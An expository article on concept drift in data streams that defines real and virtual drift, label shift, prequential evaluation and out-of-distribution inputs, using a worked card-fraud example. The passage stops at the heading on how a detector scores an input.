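# Concept drift and novelty detection in data streams: real drift, virtual drift and out-of-distribution shift

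## Data streams and the distributions that can change

Concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates a stream of data. It matters most for classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to assign each new input to a class, such as "fraud" or "genuine" for a card payment. A classifier learns from past data but works on present data, so its accuracy depends on how similar the two are. One that worked well last year may work badly now because customers have changed their spending habits, sensors have worn out or legislators have rewritten tax law. Novelty detection deals with the related problem of inputs or whole classes that have no counterpart in the training data. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, observed that similar methods had been developed independently under different names, and the terminology is still inconsistent.

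### What makes data a stream

A data stream is a sequence of examples that arrives over time, has no fixed end and is usually too long to store in full. Each example pairs an input X, such as the features of a payment, with a label Y, its true class. In *Learning from Data Streams*, Read and Žliobaitė (2022) define a stream by how an algorithm accesses it, which is one example at a time, in order of delivery, without knowing which will be the last. The order of delivery can differ from the order of events. A shuffled file read record by record is a stream in this sense, although the shuffling has destroyed any trend in it.

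Many accounts add strict limits on computation. Gama and colleagues describe streaming algorithms as examining each example in a few passes, typically just one, with limited memory and limited time per item. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, allow a single pass and want memory to grow at most sublinearly, so that a stream ten times as long needs less than ten times the storage. Read and Žliobaitė deny that such limits are inherent to streams. They informally surveyed contacts in banking, finance, energy and medicine, and found no real setting in which a system may keep data long enough to update a model but not long enough to buffer it. They are surely right about card payments, since a bank keeps its payment records anyway and can retrain on a year of them.

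Labels are the scarcer resource. Read and Žliobaitė argue that they arrive automatically, quickly and reliably only in forecasting, where tomorrow's temperature becomes known tomorrow. A fraud label typically waits for a customer's complaint and the dispute that follows, which takes weeks in the example that Prati and de Faria (2026) give in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. The time between an input's arrival and the arrival of its true label is the label delay. Some labels never arrive at all: a lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Prati and de Faria put both defects into one expression, which equals 1 when the label of example k is available at time t and 0 otherwise:

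$$O_k(t) = \mathbf{1}[k + \Delta_k \le t] \cdot A_k$$

Here Δ is the label delay, and A is 1 if the label ever arrives. Labels can be immediate or late, and complete or partial, which gives four settings. Payment streams tend to have the worst combination, late and partial labels. If labels go missing at random, the labelled payments are a smaller but still representative sample. If the classifier's decisions determine which labels go missing, an error rate computed from the labelled payments alone can be badly biased.

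### The concept behind the stream

A concept is the joint distribution P(X,Y) that generates the stream at a given time, meaning the probability of every combination of input and label. Analysts see only examples drawn from this distribution. An older definition treated a concept as a rule that gives each input exactly one class. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) reject that definition in *Characterizing Concept Drift* because objects with identical features can belong to different classes. For example, a cardholder and a thief can make card purchases that look exactly alike.

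An invented payment stream makes this concrete. Its payments have a single feature, size, which is either small or large. Large payments make up 20% of the total. Fraud occurs in 1% of small payments and 10% of large ones. Out of 10,000 payments, the expected counts are:

| | Genuine | Fraud | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7,920 | 80 | 8,000 |
| Large | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| All | 9,720 | 280 | 10,000 |

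Fraud therefore occurs in 2.8% of payments overall. The bank holds a payment for checking when the classifier estimates a fraud probability above 15%. This threshold makes sense if letting a fraud pass costs the bank about 5.7 times as much as holding a genuine payment (85 divided by 15). Suppose the classifier has learned both fraud rates exactly. Even large payments then get an estimate of only 10%, so at first the bank holds nothing and all 280 frauds go through. The fraud rate among large payments would have to rise by more than half before the bank should hold any of them.

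There are two ways to split the joint distribution into factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y|X) = P(Y)\,P(X|Y)$$

The first product corresponds to the rows of the table. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, 80% small payments and 20% large. P(Y|X), the posterior, is the probability of each label given the input, which for fraud is 1% if the payment is small and 10% if it is large. The second product corresponds to the columns. P(Y) gives the class frequencies, 97.2% genuine and 2.8% fraud, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs within each class. About 71% of frauds are large (200 of 280), compared with 18.5% of genuine payments. Both products give the same 2% probability that a payment is a large fraud, as 0.20 × 0.10 or as 0.028 × 0.714.

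The row version suits the bank's decision because the bank compares the posterior, P(Y|X), with its threshold. The column version often fits a causal explanation better because thieves and cardholders are separate populations with separate habits. Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(Y)P(X|Y)/P(X), converts between the two versions.

Webb and colleagues point out that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) also changes. The overall fraud rate, for example, is the average of the two posteriors weighted by P(X), 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

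### Drift and its patterns in time

Concept drift, or drift for short, is any change over time in P(X,Y). Researchers divide it into real drift, which changes the posterior, P(Y|X), and virtual drift, which changes the input distribution, P(X).

How records are collected can affect whether they show drift. Suppose large payments are more common at night. An auditor who samples payments at noon each day finds a constant mix, while a colleague who samples them every hour finds a changing one. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) therefore defines drift as a property of the generating process together with the times at which observations occur. A process drifts if two observation times picked at random have a nonzero chance of having different distributions. This is equivalent to statistical dependence between the data and time, so in a drifting payment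 stream, a payment's size and label carry some information about when it took place.

Authors disagree about whether predictable changes count as drift. Read and Žliobaitė use "drift" only for unforeseeable change and treat the yearly return of summer heat as part of the concept. Webb and colleagues count seasonal change as cyclical drift. The broader definition is more practical for monitoring a classifier, because a model without calendar features can lose accuracy in December even when the seasonal change is predictable.

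Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, give each drift a start point, an end point and a width, the number of examples between them. Four patterns recur in the literature:

- In abrupt drift, a new concept replaces the old one at a single point, so the width is zero.
- In gradual drift, old and new concepts coexist for a while, and a growing share of examples comes from the new one.
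- In incremental drift, the concept itself moves through intermediate stages.
- In recurring drift, an earlier concept returns.

Gradual and incremental drift can be impossible to tell apart in coarse data. If the share of large payments moves from 20% to 40%, it may be 30% at the halfway point under either type of drift. Exact amounts could reveal the difference, because gradual drift would mix two spending patterns, while incremental drift would shift a single pattern upwards. Terminology also varies. Webb and colleagues call the mixture of two concepts "probabilistic drift", show that it can also be incremental, and use "gradual" for any drift that proceeds in small enough steps.

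Gama and colleagues warn against adapting a model to an outlier, such as a single odd payment. Webb and colleagues use the term blip drift for a case between an outlier and a lasting change, in which a short run of examples comes from a different concept. Their example is Cyber Monday, when online shops discount heavily for one day. A bank that retrained its model on that day's payments would have the wrong model the next day.

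### Prequential evaluation

Cross-validation, the usual way to test a classifier on a fixed data set, mixes up the order of the examples and so hides any change over time. Streams need prequential evaluation instead. *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) explains that the word is short for "predictive sequential", and Prati and de Faria trace the method to work by Dawid in 1984. The classifier first predicts the class of an input. When the true label arrives, the evaluator records whether the prediction was right, and then the classifier learns from the example. Because every example is used for testing before it is used for training, the method doesn't need a separate test set.

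The evaluator must still decide how to average the errors. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) uses "test-then-train" for the plain average over all predictions so far and "prequential" for versions that forget old predictions. Gama and colleagues use both terms for all of these methods. The choice of average has a large effect on the measured error after a change. While the bank holds no payments, its error rate equals the fraud rate, 2.8%. If this rate lasts for 100,000 payments and then doubles to 5.6%, the plain average after another 10,000 payments is only 3.05%, whereas the average over a sliding window of the latest 10,000 payments is about 5.6%.

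A fading factor α, a number between 0 and 1, forgets more smoothly:

$$E_t = \alpha E_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_t$$

The loss ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. This average effectively covers about 1/(1 − α) examples, so α = 0.9999 corresponds to 10,000 payments. In the same example, it would be near 4.6% after those 10,000 payments and still rising. It takes less storage than a window because it keeps one running number instead of every outcome in the window.

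Shorter windows react faster, but they may contain no fraud, which leaves the share of frauds caught undefined. If payments arrive independently and 2.8% are fraudulent, a window of W payments contains no fraud with probability (1 − 0.028)^W, or about 6% for 100 payments. Fraud-free windows are far more common when fraud comes in bursts. Prati and de Faria simulated bursty rare classes that made up about 8% of arrivals, and found that 57.6% of 60-example windows lacked the rare class, compared with under 1% predicted by the formula for independent arrivals.

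All of this assumes that each label arrives before the next input, which does not happen with fraud. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) keeps each prediction in a queue until its label arrives, then scores the original prediction. With a label delay of 30 days, an error rate computed today therefore describes how the classifier performed on payments a month ago. Where delays are long and uneven, practitioners may instead collect examples into blocks and test or retrain on each block once its labels arrive. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning in Delayed Label* (2024), a study of fraud detection, calls this scheme interleaved chunks.

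### Four changes to the payment stream

Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, mention holiday spending, new fraud tactics and the spread of mobile wallets among the things that alter payment data. The invented stream can change in similar ways, each time starting from the table above:

- Customers make more large payments, as they might before a holiday.
- Fraudsters turn to large payments.
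- Fraud rises generally, perhaps because thieves have obtained a fresh batch of card numbers.

Fourth, customers may start making a new kind of payment, for instance through a mobile wallet launched after the bank trained its classifier. The stream may then contain unfamiliar inputs, a novel class, or both.

These descriptions give causes but don't specify which factor of P(X,Y) changes. The bank's figures may not show this either. More large payments, as in a busy shopping season, can push the overall fraud rate above 2.8%, and so can a general rise in fraud. A bank that watched only this rate could not tell which had happened.

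## Deciding whether a change is real or virtual drift

Real drift changes the posterior, P(Y|X), for inputs that already occurred under the earlier concept. Virtual drift changes the input distribution, P(X), but leaves the posterior for those inputs unchanged. If a bank's customers start making more large payments, and 10% of large payments are still fraudulent, the drift is virtual. If the fraudulent share rises to 30%, the drift is real. Both kinds can occur at once.

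Most recent authors use definitions close to these. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, calls drift real if P(Y|X) has changed and virtual if only P(X) has changed, and Khan and Sadaoui define the terms the same way. But "virtual drift" has also meant a change in P(X) that forces a model update, any change in P(X) at all, a change in class frequencies, and the arrival of new labels. An analyst who reports that "the drift was virtual" may therefore mean that the bank can leave its classifier alone or, under another definition, that the bank must update it.

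### Where the terms came from

The terms "real drift" and "virtual drift" go back to 1993, when Widmer and Kubat, in *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking*, distinguished changes in the world from changes that exist only in a computer model of it. Their examples of real drift were changes in fashion and language, such as the shifting meaning of "conservatism". They attributed virtual drift to the learner's limited view of the world. Its data might lack a relevant feature, or one kind of example might dominate for a long time before another appeared. They noted that growing a palm tree takes different techniques in Africa and at the Arctic Circle, so a robot's rules will fail when it travels between such places, although neither place has changed.

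The missing-feature case doesn't fit the modern definition. Suppose half of large payments are made online, where 18% are fraudulent, and half in shops, where 2% are, so the overall fraud rate for large payments is the usual 10%. If the online share rises to 90%, that rate becomes 16.4%, above the 15% at which the bank holds a payment. For a bank that records where each payment took place, P(X) changes while both posteriors stay fixed, so the drift is virtual. If a bank records only size, its posterior for large payments rises, so the drift is real. Widmer and Kubat would call it virtual for both banks, because the posterior changes only when the records omit where payments took place. They conceded that the two types are hard to separate in some cases.

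*Tolerating Concept and Sampling Shift in Lazy Learning* (Salganicoff, 1997) instead bases the distinction on what changes in the data. Concept shift is a change in the function from inputs to outputs, and sampling shift is a change in how often each input occurs. The distinction matters in practice for lazy learners, which store examples and compare new inputs with them. Deleting old examples lets them follow a changing function but reduces their accuracy when the sampling changes, presumably because some of the deleted examples were still correct.

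Later authors did not settle on either version. According to Gama and colleagues, Tsymbal in 2004 used virtual drift to mean a change in the data distribution that moves the decision boundary, the border between inputs assigned to different classes, while Delany and colleagues in 2005 used it to mean drift that does not affect the target concept. These definitions seem opposed, but they may be compatible if Tsymbal meant the model's boundary rather than the true one. Cossu and colleagues' summary of the early sense, as a change in P(X) that makes a model update necessary, is consistent with that reading. Gama and colleagues are themselves inconsistent, first describing virtual drift as a change in P(X) that does not affect P(Y|X), and a few lines later as a change in P(X) without that condition.

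Some authors associate virtual drift with changes in class frequencies. *Diversity of Ensembles for Data Stream Classification* (Abassi, 2019) describes it as a change in the class priors, P(Y), that leaves the concept itself unchanged. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) is about continual learning, in which a model must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. It uses "virtual concept drift" for the arrival of new labels, equates the term with label shift, and states that P(Y|X) stays fixed.

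Confusion over whether a change is real or virtual drift may come partly from the word "concept". Some researchers use it to mean the whole joint distribution, as *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing* explains, while others use it to mean a rule that picks out one class. In a well-known artificial stream of coloured blocks, the rule changes from "small and red" to "green or circular". Under the second definition, a class can become more common without the concept changing.

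Read and Žliobaitė define real drift as a change in P(X|Y) instead of P(Y|X), and virtual drift as a change in P(X) that leaves P(X|Y) fixed. P(X) is the average of the class distributions P(X|Y), weighted by P(Y), so if P(X|Y) stays fixed, P(X) can change only if P(Y) does. Their virtual drift is therefore the same as label shift. *Lyapunov-Stable Adaptive Control for Multimodal Concept Drift* (2025) also uses P(X|Y) in its formula for real drift, but its text describes the distribution of the target given the input, so the formula is probably a slip.

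Cerqueira and colleagues use "virtual drift" in the unconditional sense, to mean any change in P(X). Hinder and colleagues do too, and give "data drift" as another name for it. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) follows the same usage. Under this definition, a change can be both real and virtual, so finding that P(X) has changed does not rule out a change in the posterior.

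### Three changes to the payment stream

The invented payment stream shows that whether a change counts as real or virtual drift can depend on the definition used. The table starts from the original stream and makes one change at a time. In the last column, fraud doubles while thieves and cardholders behave as before.

| | Original stream | More large payments | Fraudsters turn to large payments | Fraud doubles |
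|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large payments, share of all | 20% | 50% | 20% | 21.5% |
| Fraud rate, small payments | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Fraud rate, large payments | 10% | 10% | 30% | 18.6% |
| Fraud rate, all payments | 2.8% | 5.5% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Large payments, share of frauds | 71% | 91% | 88% | 71% |
| Large payments, share of genuine | 18.5% | 48% | 15% | 18.5% |

When customers make more large payments, the fraud rate for each payment size stays the same, so the drift is virtual by the posterior definition. The overall fraud rate almost doubles because large payments, which are riskier, have become more common. The bank still has no reason to hold any payments. Out of 10,000 payments, holding every large one would stop 500 frauds and 4,500 genuine payments. That is nine genuine payments per fraud, and the bank's threshold allows at most 5.7. P(Y) changes here but the posterior does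 not, which may be why some authors classify any change in priors as virtual drift.

When fraudsters turn to large payments, the posterior probability of fraud for large payments triples, but P(X) does not change. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) lists "actual drift" as a name for this combination. The bank should now hold large payments, since it would stop only 2.3 genuine ones for each fraudulent one, but a monitor that tracked only payment sizes would not detect the change.

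Khan and Sadaoui give nearly the same two examples but reverse the names. They call a change in consumers' holiday spending real drift and a change in fraudsters' tactics virtual drift, although their own formulas seem to imply the opposite. Knowing what caused a change isn't enough to classify it. For example, holiday shopping might also change the fraud rate among payments of a given size, which would be real drift.

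### Why label shift changes the posterior

The doubling of fraud is a case of label shift, because P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed. If a change in priors were always virtual, the fraud rate among large payments would still be 10%. Bayes' rule gives a different answer:

$$P(\text{fraud}\,|\,\text{large}) = \frac{P(\text{fraud})\,P(\text{large}\,|\,\text{fraud})}{P(\text{large})}$$

Before the change, the posterior is 0.028 × 0.714 / 0.200 = 0.10. Afterwards, the share of large payments is 0.056 × 0.714 + 0.944 × 0.185 = 0.215, and the posterior is 0.056 × 0.714 / 0.215 = 0.186. The numerator doubles but the denominator grows by only 7%, so the posterior nearly doubles. It crosses the bank's 15% threshold, which changes what the bank should do. This label shift is real drift by the posterior definition.

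The general rule is easier to see in odds, the probability of fraud divided by the probability of a genuine payment:

$$\frac{P(\text{fraud}\,|\,x)}{P(\text{genuine}\,|\,x)} = \frac{P(\text{fraud})}{P(\text{genuine})} \times \frac{P(x\,|\,\text{fraud})}{P(x\,|\,\text{genuine})}$$

Label shift changes only the ratio of the priors, so it multiplies the odds of fraud by the same number for every input, here 2.06. This raises the probability of fraud from 10% to 18.6% for large payments and from 1% to 2% for small ones. By the same formula, the bank should start to hold large payments when the overall fraud rate passes about 4.4%.

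The exception is an input that can belong to only one class. Its odds are zero or infinite, so multiplying them changes nothing. In an example from Gama and colleagues, someone looking for a flat wants news about dwelling houses, not holiday homes. If a crisis leads to more articles about dwelling houses, relevant articles become more common, but each article is as relevant as it was before. Lesort and colleagues state that P(Y|X) stays the same under label shift, which is correct for classes this cleanly separated but wrong for card fraud, where a thief's purchase can look just like a cardholder's.

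Prati and de Faria also describe class prevalence changing while P(Y|X) stays the same. To distinguish this from a decline in the classifier's ability to separate the classes, they monitor recall (the share of frauds caught) and specificity (the share of genuine payments let through), neither of which depends on P(Y) when P(X|Y) is fixed. These measures are a good check on that ability, but they do not show whether the classifier's threshold is still right. In the payment stream, the bank holds nothing before or after fraud doubles, so recall stays at 0% and specificity at 100%, even though holding large payments would now be worthwhile and would catch 71% of frauds.

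Under Read and Žliobaitė's definition, two of the verdicts are reversed. The doubling of fraud is virtual because P(X|Y) stays fixed, and the rise in large payments is real because it changes the typical size of both fraudulent and genuine payments. Under Cerqueira and colleagues' definition, the doubling of fraud is both real and virtual, since it also raises the share of large payments from 20% to 21.5%. The posterior definition suits the bank best because the bank compares the posterior with its threshold.

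### Drift as dependence on time

All of these comparisons involve one date before a change and one date after it. Hinder and colleagues need no such dates, because they treat drift as statistical dependence between the data and the time of observation, T, an equivalence derived in *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019). Real drift is a conditional version of this:

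$$Y \not\perp T \mid X$$

Under real drift, the time T gives information about the label even when the input X is known. A change in P(X) means that X and T are dependent.

In the bank example, we can pool 10,000 payments from before a change with 10,000 from after it and draw a large payment at random. If fraud doubled in between, 600 of the 4,148 large payments are fraudulent, or 14.5%. Knowing the payment's date changes this estimate to 10% if it was made before the change and 18.6% if it was made after, so the drift is real. If customers only made more large payments, the estimate is 10% whatever the date, so the drift is virtual. The date then helps to predict a payment's size, but it doesn't improve the fraud estimate once the size is known.

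Training on old and new data together can also lead to wrong decisions. A classifier trained on the combined data without dates would estimate a rate of 14.5% for large payments and hold none of them, although their current rate is well above the threshold for holding them.

This formulation turns drift detection into a test of independence, for which statisticians have many methods. It also covers slow and repeated changes without having to find when the change happened. Hinder and colleagues let T stand for either clock time or different computers in a network, so the same mathematics also describes differences between places.

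Oda uses information theory to measure how strong the dependence is. Let Z record whether an example comes from the reference window or the recent window, the older and newer batches that a detector compares. The mutual information between Z and an example, meaning how much each reveals about the other, splits into two parts:

$$I(Z;X,Y) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y\,|\,X)$$

The input part, I(Z;X), is zero if P(X) has not changed. The label part, I(Z;Y|X), is zero if P(Y|X) has not changed, however much P(X) has. When fraud doubles in the payment stream and the windows are the same size, the label part is more than ten times the input part, so by this measure the label shift is mostly real drift.

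With two equal windows, the total cannot exceed ln 2, the information in one fair coin toss. If the windows share almost no inputs, the input part is already close to ln 2, so the label part must be close to zero even if the labelling rule has changed completely. Oda's monitor correctly reports "incomparable" in this situation instead of "virtual", because we cannot compare how two concepts label an input that only one of them produces.

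### New regions and new classes

Cossu and colleagues call drift virtual if it exposes the model to new input space and every earlier input keeps its class, and real if it reclassifies inputs from the space already observed. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) similarly distinguishes virtual drift, which requires supplemental learning, from real drift, which requires replacing what the model learned before.

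Cossu and colleagues divide virtual drift into two types. In zoom-in virtual drift, the stream concentrates on a region that was rare under the earlier concept. The true rule there has not changed, but the model has seen too few examples to learn it well. Suppose the bank recorded exact amounts, and only 50 of its training payments exceeded 5,000 euros. If 10% of such payments are fraudulent, the bank should expect five frauds among the 50, but it would find eight or more about 12% of the time. It would then estimate a fraud rate of at least 16% and mistakenly hold every payment of this size. This does little harm while such payments are rare, but the harm grows large once they make up a fifth of the stream. Zoom-in drift does not fit their general definition well, since the region is not new and only its share of the data has grown.

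In expansionary virtual drift, the stream enters a region where the earlier concept never produced examples. The drift is pure if all new examples come from the new region, and mixed if the old region stays active too. For example, a bank sees mixed drift when its customers start paying by mobile wallet but also keep using their cards. Cossu and colleagues point out that the rule in the old region may change at the same time, which combines virtual and real drift. This would happen if fraudsters switched from cards to wallets and the fraud rate among card payments fell.

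A novel class, one that first appears after training, can cause either real or virtual drift. Suppose criminals begin to trick customers into sending money themselves, and the bank gives these scams their own label. If the scams occur only in wallet payments, no card payment changes its class, so the new label extends the old rule and the drift is virtual. If 100 scams arrive as large card payments, in addition to the existing 2,000, the probability that a large card payment is a scam rises from zero to 4.8%. The new label then contradicts the old rule, and the drift is real.

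Bayram and colleagues classify new classes as changes in P(Y), and Lesort and colleagues count them as virtual drift, both without considering the region. The region is the better guide because it determines whether the model can keep what it has learned. Classifying by region also agrees with the independence formulation. Wallet payments exist only after the launch, so if their mix of labels stays constant from then on, the exact date adds no information about a wallet payment's label, and there is no real drift.

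Both tests depend on what the bank records. If its data do not show the method of payment, a wallet payment looks like a card payment of the same size, and a different fraud rate among wallet payments appears as a change in the posterior. Exact amounts can have the opposite effect and make a familiar kind of payment look new. For example, a payment of 5,013.27 euros may have no precedent to the cent. Someone therefore has to decide how close an input must be to earlier ones to count as familiar.

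### In what sense drift is unpredictable

Several authors consider unpredictability part of what drift means. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Žliobaitė (2010) makes the core assumption that the future is uncertain, so nobody knows for certain which distribution will generate the next example. A seasonal change therefore counts as drift if its timing is uncertain, as with ice cream sales, which peak every summer but may do so early or late. Cossu and colleagues attribute the unpredictability to the concept being hidden. Gama and colleagues generally assume that changes are unpredictable but accept that some follow known events in the environment.

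All of these are claims about what an observer knows rather than about the change itself, since the thieves who cause a change in P(Y|X) can predict it.

Real drift can be harder to anticipate than virtual drift because the inputs may not reveal it. The bank sees inputs immediately, so it can watch the share of large payments climb towards 50%. But if fraud among large payments rises to 30% while P(X) stays the same, the bank must wait weeks for labels to detect the change, and it can't predict the new rate from its old data. Label shift is easier to handle. If the bank knows the new overall fraud rate and has grounds to believe that P(X|Y) is fixed, it can use Bayes' rule to calculate the new posterior for every input.

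Žliobaitė observes that most methods assume, usually implicitly, that the next example will come from the same distribution as the latest ones. A few methods instead estimate the current distribution from the new input or try to forecast the change.

### Whether the distinction matters in practice

Žliobaitė also argued that the difference between real and virtual drift is not essential in practice, but used "virtual drift" in yet another sense, to mean a change in P(X|Y) that may or may not affect the posterior. Since the posterior depends on P(X|Y) through Bayes' rule, virtual drift in this sense will often be real drift too. This is a good objection to that definition, but a much weaker one to separating changes that alter the posterior from changes that do not. Žliobaitė mentions that P(X|Y) can change without affecting class membership. This happens in the payment stream when customers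 make more large payments and the share of large payments rises among frauds and genuine payments alike, leaving the posterior the same.

A better argument for a similar conclusion is that knowing whether drift is real or virtual does not settle whether the bank should act. A rise in the fraud rate among large payments from 10% to 14% is real drift, but the rate stays below the threshold, so no decision changes. Gama and colleagues hold that only changes that affect the predictive decision require adaptation. Virtual drift can require a new model if it concentrates inputs in a region that the old model learned badly. *When Does Oversampling Help?* suggests that virtual drift may need no handling and is worth detecting mainly for what it reveals about the data. Leaving it unhandled is safe only if the classifier's posteriors are already accurate wherever the new inputs fall.

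Real and virtual drift also occur together. Bayram and colleagues note that P(X) and the posterior often change at the same time, and Oda found both kinds of drift in every documented change in INSECTS, a benchmark stream whose changes follow a controlled temperature profile. For such streams, it makes more sense to ask how much of each kind is present than to label a change as one or the other.

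The distinction is still useful when labels are expensive. Oda compared retraining after every alarm with never retraining, on artificial streams. In a stream modelled on the coloured blocks, where the labelling rule changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. Where only P(X) changed, retraining used 2,000 labels to raise accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. The model had evidently learned the rule well enough to handle the new mix of inputs, but a bank can't assume that its own model has. Even so, a bank that pays investigators to label payments would want to know whether the rule or only P(X) had changed before it ordered 2,000 labels.

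### Matching terms from other fields

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers who work with fixed data sets speak of dataset shift when the joint distribution differs between training and testing, and Bayram and colleagues treat concept drift as its counterpart for streams. "Concept shift" is the least reliable of the names because researchers use it differently. Salganicoff used it for a change in the relation between inputs and outputs, but Hinder and colleagues note that some authors use it to mean abrupt drift. The stream terms below follow the posterior definition.

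| What changes | Stream term | Term elsewhere | In the payment stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X), with P(Y\|X) fixed | Virtual drift | Covariate shift | Large payments rise to 50% of the total |
| P(Y), with P(X\|Y) fixed | Real drift if classes overlap, though many authors call it virtual | Label shift, prior shift, target shift | Fraud doubles to 5.6% |
| P(Y\|X), with or without a change in P(X) | Real drift | Concept shift, conditional change | Fraud among large payments rises to 30% |
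| P(X,Y) in any way | Concept drift | Dataset shift | Any of these |

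## Separating drift from out-of-distribution inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input that a person or program judges not to come from the distribution behind the training data. All other inputs are in-distribution, or familiar. The idea developed mainly in image recognition. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and should reject it instead of naming a dish. Drift and OOD inputs can both make a classifier unreliable, and the same system often monitors for both, but a stream can have either without the other.

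### A process over time and a single input

Drift is a property of a process over time, so no single input can show it. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) points out that nobody can estimate a distribution from one sample. Suppose large payments rise from 20% of a bank's payment stream to 50%. One large payment doesn't reveal the change, since the bank has always had them. But among 100 payments at the old rate, the bank would expect about 20 large ones, with a standard deviation of 4, so 50 would be 7.5 standard deviations too many. An OOD detector, by contrast, can flag a payment in an unknown currency as soon as it arrives, even if no other such payment follows.

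Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, treat out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and shift detection as different statistical tests. In OOD detection, the null hypothesis is that one example comes from the training distribution. In shift detection, it is that a window of examples has the same distribution as a reference window. They consider single-example tests suitable for finding anomalies but poorly suited to finding shifts.

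The two tasks also use different points of comparison. Drift is a difference between two periods of the stream, while an OOD input differs from the training data. Suppose the bank trains its classifier in January, and mobile wallets launch in June and quickly settle at 10% of payments. In June, the stream drifts and wallet payments are OOD. By December, the stream has been stable for months, so comparing November with December shows no drift, but wallet payments are still OOD for the January classifier. If the bank then retrains on autumn data, wallet payments are no longer OOD, although the stream has not changed.

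Finally, drift can occur entirely within the support of the old distribution, the region over which its probability is spread. When the fraud rate among large payments rises from 10% to 30%, every payment still looks like thousands in the training data, so a detector that examines inputs one at a time cannot detect the change.

### Four combinations

The payment stream can show drift and OOD inputs in any combination:

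| | No drift | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| **No OOD inputs** | Payment sizes and fraud rates stay as they were in training | Fraud among large payments rises from 10% to 30% |
| **OOD inputs** | Faulty card terminals garble 1% of payments, every month | Wallets launch, and with them a new class of scam |

The garbled payments are OOD only if the training data lacked them, perhaps because an analyst deleted unreadable records before training. If the analyst had left them in, the classifier would have seen about 100 in every 10,000 payments. Dadalto and colleagues describe a shifted distribution as a mixture, which shows why a steady trickle is not drift. With a time index added, their formula is:

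$$q_t = (1-\beta_t)\,p + \beta_t\,v_t$$

Here p is the training distribution, v is a different source of data, and β is the share of the stream that comes from v. In the garbled payments example, β is 0.01 every month, so the stream stays the same over time even though it differs from the training data. It drifts if β or v changes, for instance if more terminals break or the faulty ones start to garble payments in another way.

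A novel class causes both drift and OOD inputs only if its members look different from familiar ones. Scams that arrive through wallets look different, at least until the bank retrains. Scams that look like ordinary large card payments cause real drift without producing recognisably OOD inputs, even though their class is new.

Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately. Shang, Zhang and Lu (2025, *Novelty-aware concept drift detection for neural networks*) note that drift detectors raise alarms when new classes appear and novelty detectors raise alarms when known classes drift, so a bank that runs one of each still can't tell which problem it has. They propose removing a fixed percentage of the most distant examples and comparing the rest with the old data. If the rest has not changed, the cause was novelty; otherwise it was drift. This seems reasonable if wallet scams make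 up 1% of payments and the bank removes 5%. It would fail if the new class grew beyond 5%, or if its members were not especially distant.

### Semantic shift, covariate shift and a clash of names

OOD researchers distinguish semantic shift, in which inputs come from classes absent in training, from covariate shift, in which known classes change in appearance. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as independent axes and detecting each as useful for a different reason. In a self-driving car whose classifier was not trained on bicycles, the detector needs to flag a bicycle as unknown. It also needs to flag nightfall, because the classifier may perform worse in the dark even on classes it was trained on.

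Usually, only semantic shift counts as OOD. In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) treat covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to classify them. Some benchmarks follow this definition, such as the full-spectrum benchmark in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which adds altered images of known classes to the in-distribution set. But in *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) call the task "notoriously ill-defined", because in other recent work detectors are meant to flag whatever makes a classifier fail, including covariate shift. If new card terminals record genuine payments in a slightly different format, the evaluator's choice of definition determines whether flagging such a payment is a success or a false alarm.

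In its statistical sense, "covariate shift" is another name for virtual drift, so it also covers a rise in large payments, even though each payment looks familiar. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from this definition but add that some of the new inputs lie outside the training region, which would exclude this example. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) lists OOD detection among the common ways to detect a change in P(X). OOD detection works for new card terminals, but not for a change in the proportions of familiar payments.

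"Concept shift" is even more confusing, because *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept/semantic shift" for the emergence of novel classes but formally defines it as a change in P(Y|X), which is real drift. Fraud among large payments can triple without any novel class appearing, while scams that arrive only through wallets are a novel class without real drift. *Novel Class Discovery* (2023) describes covariate shift as a change in the definition of the known classes, which sounds more like real drift. The safest way to read any of these terms is to check which distributions the writer compared.

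Several neighbouring tasks have names of their own, and the survey by Yang and colleagues separates them as follows:

- Anomaly detection looks for departures from a predefined normal state.
- Novelty detection looks for inputs from new classes, usually as material for further learning rather than as errors.
- Open-set recognition also requires the classifier to label the known classes correctly.
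- Outlier detection looks for odd members of a single collection, without separate training data.

An outlier is not necessarily out-of-distribution (OOD). Payments of more than 5,000 euros may be very rare, but if the training data contain 50 of them, they come from the training distribution.

### How a detector scores an input

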